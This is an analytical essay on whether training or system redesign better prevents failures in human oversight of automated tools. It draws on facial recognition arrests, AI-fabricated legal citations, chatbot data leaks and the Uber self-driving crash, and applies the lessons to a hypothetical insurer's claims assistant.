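A court or a safety investigator can question the person who let an error through, read the emails and work out who was supposed to check what. Their report often explains a failure better than a survey or a usage log can. It can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the times the control worked and the failures nobody noticed. It also can't prove that training would have prevented the harm, since nobody can rerun the event with a trained person.

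Many accounts also come from people with a stake in how the failure is explained. Someone suing a police department has a reason to stress a lack of training, while a law firm facing sanctions has a reason to say that its training was thorough and that one lawyer ignored it.

In some of the cases below, nobody had trained the people involved. In others, people ignored their training or had a task that training could not make workable. Several cases don't fit neatly into one group.

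### Face searches without training

Police facial recognition software compares a photo of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, with a database of known faces and returns possible matches. The search then depends on a person to decide whether any match is good enough to follow up.

*Facial Recognition Services* (2023), by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that all seven law enforcement agencies it reviewed began using outside facial recognition services without requiring any training. Staff at the six agencies with available data ran about 60,000 searches while their agencies required no training. According to FEDweek, the missing training would have covered how the technology works, which photos are suitable and how to interpret the results.

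FBI officials told internal stakeholders, including an AI ethics council, that certain staff had to take training before using one service. In practice the FBI only recommended the training, and 10 of the 196 people who had accessed the service completed it. Anyone who relied on the officials' description would have underestimated the residual risk.

The figure of 60,000 is the number of searches. It does not show how many produced a wrong match or how often an agent acted on one.

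The FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023. Since June 2024, the investigative arm of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has allowed only trained staff to open an account with Clearview AI, a face search company, and it reviews the list every year. US Customs and Border Protection stopped using both of its face search services and created an online course for staff who plan to use any in future. Tying accounts to training is probably the most reliable of these measures, because an untrained agent can't ignore it. GAO has marked its training recommendations to all three agencies as implemented, which confirms that the requirements exist but doesn't show whether trained agents choose fewer wrong matches.

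### The arrest of Robert Williams

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home in January 2020 for a theft from a watch shop that he had not committed. Officers had run a facial recognition search on a blurry still from surveillance footage, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. The poor image contributed to the failure, as did poor oversight. The police then showed a photo lineup to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. She had seen the thief only in the same footage, so her choice added little independent evidence.

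The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose lawyers represented Williams, writes in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time and had failed to train officers on the dangers of misusing it. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police department said that general policies on technology had guided its staff, which could also be true if the ACLU's account is correct.

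Detroit settled the case in June 2024. It agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports, and did not admit liability. The terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce them for four years. They combine training with new procedures:

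| Weak point | What detectives learn | What the procedure requires |
|---|---|---|
| Poor search image | How image quality, lighting, face angle and obstructions affect accuracy | An examiner rejects unsuitable images |
| Wrong match | How the search and the human comparison work, and that accuracy is lower for people with darker skin | A second examiner and a supervisor sign off on the match |
| Treating a match as proof | That a match is only a lead | Police need independent evidence beyond the match and a lineup, and two commanding officers approve the arrest in writing |
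| Tainted lineup | The rules on lineups | Only people who saw the suspect in person take part, and the officer running a photo lineup does not know who the suspect is |

Precinct detectives had to complete the training within a year, and all sworn officers cover the two policies in their annual training. Anyone who requests a search must affirm that they have completed the training, or the examiner rejects the request.

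The procedures would probably do more than the training to prevent a repeat of this case. The new policy allows searches only for certain violent crimes and the most serious form of home invasion, so an examiner would reject a request about shoplifting before anyone had to judge a face. Training also can't remove a limit that the policy describes. If the culprit's photo is not in the database, every match is wrong, and a detective can't tell this by looking at a good likeness, so she needs other evidence.

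The settlement also required the department to audit past arrests that followed a face search, back to 2017, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. Such an audit can show what share of these arrests had no other support, which a single case can't. The department must also report each week how many searches it ran and how many leads they produced. The policy does not specifically require a count of wrong leads, which would be more useful for judging whether the new control works.

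### Lawyers and invented citations

A language model can convincingly cite a court case that does not exist. Lawyers who know this can avoid using one for legal research or look up every case it cites, so the control combines knowing the model's limits with overseeing its output.

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, which Charlotin summarises in the public database *AI Hallucination Cases*. The lawyers' firm had a research subscription with limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT and filed a document citing at least six decisions it had made up. When their opponent and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

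The lawyer who did the research told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. A short lesson might have prevented the first filing, though a better legal research subscription might also have done so. A lesson might not have prevented what followed, because by then the lawyers had good reason to doubt the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. The firm had already arranged compulsory training on AI, so the judge did not order more.

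Damien Charlotin, the researcher who maintains the database, had recorded 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal software. The total grew by an average of about five cases a day between those dates.

The database may be growing because more people are using AI, judges are looking harder for invented cases, and Charlotin is adding older decisions as he finds them, so its growth does not necessarily mean that lawyers have become more careless. He mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database misses every fake citation that nobody spotted. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a British list, also counts suspected cases, so the two totals are not comparable. Most of the people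 in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. They had no employer to train them, so the total is weak evidence of whether training lawyers works.

### A firm that had warned its lawyers

*Johnson v. Dunn* is more informative about training because the law firm, Butler Snow, had anticipated the problem. In June 2023 it emailed all its lawyers that the output of language models could look well researched and be completely wrong. Anyone who wanted to use such a tool for research needed written permission from the head of their practice group and had to check the results by traditional methods. Two motions the firm filed in May 2025 still contained five false citations. *Sanctions Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025) explains how they got past these controls.

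A partner had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine legal points and added its answers to the drafts without looking up the cases. He knew the policy and admitted breaking it. A less senior lawyer, who had written the drafts and would sign the final versions, checked the partner's additions for grammar and typos but did not check that the cases existed. The head of the practice group did not read one of the motions. He skimmed the other on a Sunday night and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes.

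Neither of these two knew that the partner had used ChatGPT. Their group expected whoever added a citation to have checked it, and the junior lawyer did not normally check citations from his supervisors. As a result, none of the three lawyers whose names were on both motions had verified the new cases.

An insurer that adds a second reviewer could have the same problem. If two claims handlers each miss 10% of wrong denials and work independently, only 1% get past both. If the second handler approves whatever the first has approved, 10% still get through, the same as with one handler.

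The judge publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. She did not sanction their firm, Butler Snow, because she found that it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct. Her finding was about whether the firm had acted in bad faith, and it doesn't show that an emailed warning is an effective control. Butler Snow promised more training and a new step before each filing in which someone confirms that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. It said it needed to make clear that junior lawyers who sign a document must verify it, even if it came from a senior colleague.

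Butler Snow also paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings by the same group of lawyers, and the reviewers found no other made-up citations. The partner said he had used a public chatbot to find cases only for these two motions, so he skipped the check both times he needed it, even though five bad citations are few compared with the number reviewed.

### A firm that had trained them

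Butler Snow's lawyers had received a warning and a rule, but not a training course. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a large New York law firm, did not let its lawyers use generative AI until they had completed two training modules, and it tracked and verified completion. The training covered invented citations and their consequences in past cases, and included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything".

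In April 2026 the firm apologised to a bankruptcy court for a motion that contained AI-generated errors, which a rival firm had noticed. It listed corrections to about 40 passages in the motion and related documents, some of which contained quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. Some of the errors were human rather than AI-generated. The firm said that the people who prepared the motion had not followed its AI policy, and that its separate citation review had also missed the errors.

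The citation review missed human errors as well as AI ones, so more training on AI would probably not have been enough to fix it. The firm did not tell the court who had skipped the checks or why. Time may have been short because it was an emergency motion, or the training modules may never have given lawyers practice in finding false quotations. The firm could prove that its lawyers had completed the course, but in this case completion did not predict whether they would check a citation.

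A penalty does not always stop someone from repeating an error. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* describes a New York lawyer, working alone, who three times filed documents with invented cases or misattributed quotations. The judge ended the case by ruling against his client.

Some judges nevertheless order training as part of the punishment. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. A course could help someone who does not know the risk, but it seems poorly suited to someone who knows it and skips the check anyway. Lawyers who buy a specialist research tool still need to check its output, since a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that leading legal tools gave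 false information 17% to 33% of the time.

### Confidential files in public chatbots

The Melbourne survey suggests that putting company data into public AI tools is common, but few incidents lead to a public investigation. Details of the two best-known cases come mainly from press reports, so they are less certain than details from court documents.

In 2023, Korean media reported that Samsung's semiconductor business had three leaks within about three weeks of letting its staff use ChatGPT. Two employees had pasted in program code for help with it, and a third had entered a meeting transcript to produce minutes. Samsung had already told staff to be careful with confidential information. It responded to the leaks by limiting the length of prompts, and soon afterwards banned generative AI tools on company devices. All three employees were using the chatbot for the kind of work it does well,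 which helps to explain why a general instruction to be careful was not enough. They needed to know which material was off limits and to have an approved tool for the rest.

The other case involved Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for defending US government networks. He put sensitive contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, according to officials quoted in Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026). TRT World's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploads sensitive files to public ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the documents were marked "for official use only". The uploads set off several automated security warnings, and the Department of Homeland Security investigated the possible damage.

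Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* reports that the department had blocked ChatGPT for its staff, but that Gottumukkala had received special access after asking for it. CISA replied in a statement that he had used it under an authorised temporary exception and that the agency still blocked ChatGPT by default, according to International Business Times UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*.

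The exception replaced an automatic control with one that depended on one person's judgement. An organisation that grants such an exception should therefore handle it as a change to its treatment plan, and teach the person what they may upload before switching off the block. It is not clear whether CISA did this. In February 2026 Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala whether he had received any guidance on the scope of his use, and requested copies. Without an answer, nobody outside the agency can tell whether he lacked training or ignored it.

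### The Uber test-vehicle death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The control was a human operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in November 2019.

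The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It sounded an alert only a fraction of a second before the collision. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The board gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Uber had trained her, and its rules banned using a phone while driving. But the board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras facing the operator would have shown managers that someone was using a phone, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

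The operator had to watch a system that usually worked, alone and for long periods, and react within seconds if it failed. People get worse at this kind of monitoring the longer they do it, as stated in the nuclear safety guidance. Training can teach an operator about complacency, but it can't give her a colleague to talk to or make the car need her attention more often.

When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car, monitored operators' attention as they drove, and kept the car manufacturer's emergency braking switched on. These were mostly changes to the task and the vehicle. Because Uber made several changes at once, and fatal crashes are rare, its later record can't show which change mattered most.

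Another operator might have watched the road that evening and braked in time. But an employer needs a control that works with the people it has, on an ordinary shift, and the board's findings suggest that Uber could not rely on this one.

### Sorting the cases

The table gives the group that best fits each case and the main reason for doubt.

| Case | Best fit | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Federal face searches | No training | No count of wrong matches |
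| Robert Williams's arrest | No training | The procedures also allowed an arrest on weak evidence |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | No training | The lawyers defended the cases even after a challenge |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Training ignored | The firm had given warnings but, as far as the order shows, no practice |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Training ignored | Time pressure or a weak course could also explain it |
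| Samsung | Training ignored | Staff may have had only a general warning |
| CISA | Unclear | Nobody has published what guidance he received |
| Uber | Unworkable task | The operator also broke a clear rule |

The group an incident belongs to helps determine the remedy. People who lack the knowledge need training. If they have the knowledge and don't use it, supervision or a compulsory step in the workflow is more likely to help. An unworkable task needs to be redesigned. Organisations can easily choose the wrong group, because "training ignored" is often the most convenient answer. It is convenient because it blames one person and leaves the procedure, the staffing and the course unchanged.

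Safety investigators sometimes guard against this with a substitution test, in which they consider whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. At Butler Snow, the partner's decision to break the policy looks like an individual choice, but the junior lawyer's failure to check a supervisor's citations does not, because the head of the group said he would not have expected the junior lawyer to check them.

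Suppose one of the insurer's handlers approves a wrong denial for a burst pipe, though her training record shows that she passed the lesson on that exclusion. On a normal day, the head of claims could give the other four handlers a copy of the claim as a seeded error, without telling them which claim it is. If all four catch the error, the handler who missed it may need more practice or closer supervision. If three of them also approve the denial, the insurer should look at the task and the lesson before disciplining her.

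## Training compared with redesigning the system

An insurer whose claims handlers miss wrong denials can train the handlers or change the system so that fewer wrong denials reach them. Safety engineers, critics of oversight laws and regulators disagree about how much to ask of people, but less than it seems, because each group tends to have a different kind of task in mind.

### Why safety engineers rank training low

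In *Hierarchy of Controls*, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ranks the ways an employer can protect workers from a hazard. The table lists the levels from most to least effective, with a rough equivalent of each for the claims assistant.

| Level | Workplace example | Equivalent at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
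| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Stop using the assistant for denials |
| Substitution | Replace solvent-based inks with plant-based ones | Buy an assistant that makes fewer errors |
| Engineering controls | Ventilation or a protective barrier | Software that blocks a denial when the cited exclusion cannot apply |
| Administrative controls | Training, job rotation, rest breaks | Training handlers and rotating them between tasks |
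| Personal protective equipment | Gloves, respirators | No close equivalent |

The first three levels rank higher because they work with little human action, while the other two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. The best engineering controls also resist tampering and do not make the job harder. CDC still advises employers to train staff to use whichever controls they choose.

The ranking is a rule of thumb about physical hazards and fits software imperfectly. Once a solvent is removed from a building, it cannot harm anyone there, but a software block can stop working after an update.

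Hospitals have a similar ranking. *Education as a low-value improvement intervention* (Soong and Shojania, 2019), an editorial, puts education at the bottom, just below new rules and far below automation and forcing functions, which make the wrong action difficult or impossible. It discusses an Australian programme that tried to reduce unnecessary prescriptions of drugs that reduce stomach acid. Family doctors received educational material and figures comparing their prescribing with that of their colleagues. Pharmacies dispensed 1.7% less of the drugs, but the programme mainly aimed to get more patients to stop taking them or move to a lower dose, and neither rate changed significantly.

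Soong and Shojania give three reasons why education has disappointing results. Staff may already know what to do but fail to do it, as when a nurse who knows she should check for allergies forgets. They may need the knowledge so rarely that they lose it. Or something other than a lack of knowledge may be the obstacle, as when a doctor orders a scan she considers unnecessary because a surgeon will not see the patient without one. All three could happen at the insurer, and a better course would not help with the third.

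Their criticism applies mainly to lectures and handouts. They write that active methods, such as visits to individual clinicians, can work about as well as computerised prompts, though these methods take more staff time. In randomised trials on cutting unnecessary care, education combined with feedback on clinicians' own records worked better than either alone. The low rank is therefore a stronger argument against an online module than against practice on seeded errors with an explanation after each one.

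### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals and concluded that these policies have two flaws. One is that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. London police officers, for example, judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, typically in harmful ways that increased detention and in some places widened racial gaps.

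An oversight rule can also make a bad system look safe, and it shifts blame from the people who bought the system to the person operating it. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although by his own account the face recognition system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green also sees a contradiction in the task itself. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ran into a related problem when it allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same sentence without the score, but a score that never changes a sentence has no use.

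The evidence is good enough that nobody should assume oversight works. It is weaker on what people could learn to do, and Green lists training among the measures researchers still need to evaluate. He argues that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, which fits the results of the spacecraft simulation.

Many of his examples also involve predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as a judge's prediction of whether a defendant will commit another crime. A claims handler can look up whether an exclusion applies to occupied houses, so her job is probably easier to do well.

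### Why regulators keep people involved

Green notes that when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it called human oversight and other mechanisms "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. The final Act requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, and ISO/IEC 42001 has a broader competence requirement.

One reason to keep people is fairness. A system that applies fixed rules treats like cases alike, but it can't respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw. Suppose a pipe bursts while a customer is in hospital, and her policy counts a house as empty after 30 days. The assistant might be right that the exclusion applies, but a person still has to decide whether the insurer should make an exception, because no software check can decide that.

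Green would keep people involved in such decisions. He would leave the algorithm out when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, and rely mostly on the algorithm when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In mixed cases, he would have people decide by default and involve the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps them. Regulators have a good argument for giving a person the final decision, but his main objection is that this argument doesn't show that the person will notice the system's errors.

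Expertise seems to help people resist wrong AI advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors used AI advice on skin conditions. Wrong advice lowered the public's accuracy, while the doctors' accuracy held up. Medical students who did the doctors' task were more easily misled than the doctors, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI.

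However, the doctors may have had little accuracy to lose, since their first choice without AI was the correct diagnosis only 11.5% of the time. In a study of 27 radiologists, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, readers did well on their own, but wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Employers that hire experts as reviewers can expect fewer missed errors, but should still measure how many their reviewers miss.

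### What changes to the screen can add

The most direct evidence on design comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each case.

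Doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anything from slight to large. For comparison, in the team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered doctors' scores by 14 points. Everyone in the new trial had training, so the result shows what design can add to training, but not whether the traffic light would work as well for untrained doctors or could replace the course.

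The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial doesn't separate their effects. The score also covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad advice and how much from using good advice better.

The traffic light could mislead people. According to the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Other models may easily spot an error planted by a researcher but share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes naturally. A wrong recommendation would then get a high rating and might look safer than it would without the light. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is still hard to calculate reliably how certain a language model should be. For an assistant that is right 96% of the time, the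 same rule would show red whenever average confidence fell below 96%, which might happen so often that handlers would ignore it.

A system can also hide its recommendation until the person has made a first decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others with 199 online participants, who replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. Some participants decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation immediately.

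The three designs did not eliminate overreliance, and people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought. The main result combines the three designs, so it only partly supports having people decide before they see the advice. But Xu and colleagues compared the two orders directly and found that, when the advice was wrong, both the public and the doctors did worse if they saw it before making their own judgement. Columbia DBMI adds that doctors were especially deferential when the advice came first with an explanation written by a language model.

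A design change can also make users less accurate. Developers often add explanations to help users spot errors. In the same study, wrong advice lowered the public's accuracy by 21.1 percentage points when it came with a language model's explanation, and by 14.6 points when people saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence. An employer should therefore test a new screen with seeded errors, as it would test a course.

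### How effort changes what reviewers do

Small details of a task can change how often people intervene. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half only had to mark any wrong figures. The others also had to enter the right ones, and they made fewer corrections and missed more errors.

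The people who had to enter a figure also wrongly "corrected" fewer figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the analysis accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept any figure, right or wrong, without making them worse at telling the two apart. The result therefore doesn't show that corrections should always take as little effort as possible.

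At the insurer, a long form for every overturned denial would probably have the same effect. The form might help a team that overturns too many sound recommendations but harm one that misses too many errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people flag errors and correct them. One handler could flag a doubtful denial with a single click, and a colleague could work out the right decision. This would also add a second check before anyone overturned a sound recommendation.

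In the same experiment, people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Paying a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. An easier form would not solve the problem with the second kind of error. These errors are a better target for training, because people had the rules in front of them and did not know how to apply them.

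### Design alternatives for the three controls

The insurer could support human oversight with automatic checks. For example, software can stop a denial if the assistant cites the exclusion for empty houses but the policy record shows that someone lives in the house. Suppose such checks stop half of the 100 wrong denials a month. Handlers can then miss five of the remaining 50 and stay within the limit, so they need to catch 90% instead of 95%. That may be no easier, because the checks will have removed the most obvious errors. The checks also depend on accurate records, and handlers may assume that any denial that passes the checks is correct.

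The insurer could also have handlers review fewer recommendations. Anthropic did something similar when it replaced most of Claude Code's permission requests with an automated check. Suppose the assistant recommends 1,500 denials a month. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each would take 250 of the team's 750 hours, and handlers would find an error in one of every 15 denials. The other 500 hours would cover 3,000 of the 8,500 remaining recommendations. If errors are spread evenly among those 8,500, about 194 errors would go out without review.

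That is far above the total of 40 in the treatment plan, though few of the errors would be wrong denials. The head of claims would have to accept the higher number openly or find another control for the errors. Handlers would also need to know that they were the last check on denials. If the insurer wanted handlers to decide before seeing the recommendation, it would have to mix other claims into the queue. Otherwise, they would guess that every claim in it was a recommended denial.

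Software can support limit awareness by blocking tasks that the assistant handles badly. A scanner could detect handwriting and send the form straight to a handler, and a search of the policy database could find claims that two policies cover. If the scanner catches 95% of the 200 handwritten forms that arrive each month, it will miss ten. No more than four a month may get through, so clerks still have to catch at least six. They may become worse at this once the scanner catches most of the forms. Some may also retype a handwritten form to get it past the block, especially if manual claims take days longer. Like the lesson on handwriting, the block needs retesting with each new version of the assistant.

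Each half of data-entry discipline has a design alternative. One is a filter that stops restricted data before it reaches the assistant. If staff let restricted details through on ten of the 1,000 monthly claims with medical records, a filter that stops nine of them would bring the insurer down to its limit of one. Staff must still recognise diagnoses in ordinary words that the filter misses, and know what to do when it blocks something the assistant needs. A filter that blocks too much may lead staff to use a public chatbot on their own phones. Managers can also weaken a filter by granting exceptions, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA did when it let its acting director use ChatGPT.

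The form can improve input quality by checking each field as the clerk fills it in. A rule that flags any loss date before the start of cover would have caught the handler who typed 3 March instead of 3 April. It would not catch 13 April, which is just as wrong but falls within the period of cover. If the field is compulsory, a clerk who doesn't know the date may invent one to reach the next screen, so the form needs an "unknown" option that holds the claim until someone has asked the customer.

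### Choosing between them

The insurer should decide separately for each control, starting from the residual risk it is willing to accept:

1. If the use would be wrong even with a perfectly accurate system, do not deploy it. Do the same if one failure would be intolerable and only a person's attention stands in the way.
2. If a fixed rule can recognise the error and blocking it causes little extra work, redesign the system.
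3. If recognising the error takes judgement, train staff and test them with the time, information and authority they will have in normal work. If they meet the limit, keep the training and repeat the test. If they fail because of the working conditions, change those conditions first.
4. If software stops only some of the errors, or people must handle the cases it blocks, do both. Measure how many errors get past the software and the staff together.
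5. If the remaining risk is still above the limit, do not deploy the system for that use.

Under this rule, the insurer would redesign the form to catch loss dates that fall before cover begins, and train handlers to judge hardship cases. For wrong denials and medical records, it would do both. If trained handlers with automatic checks still missed more than 5% of wrong denials, the insurer could let the assistant recommend only payments and have people decide denials without it.

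Green would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system, and treat oversight as ineffective until tests show otherwise. This is a sensible default for decisions that can do serious harm. The insurer can collect the evidence before launch by having handlers review recommendations on closed claims, where a missed error won't harm any customer.

Sometimes the system is already in use and the better design is months away. The CDC considers training and other administrative controls useful while an employer puts stronger controls in place. In that case, the treatment plan should record the training as temporary and include a date for replacing it and a catch rate below which the insurer will stop using the system for that task.
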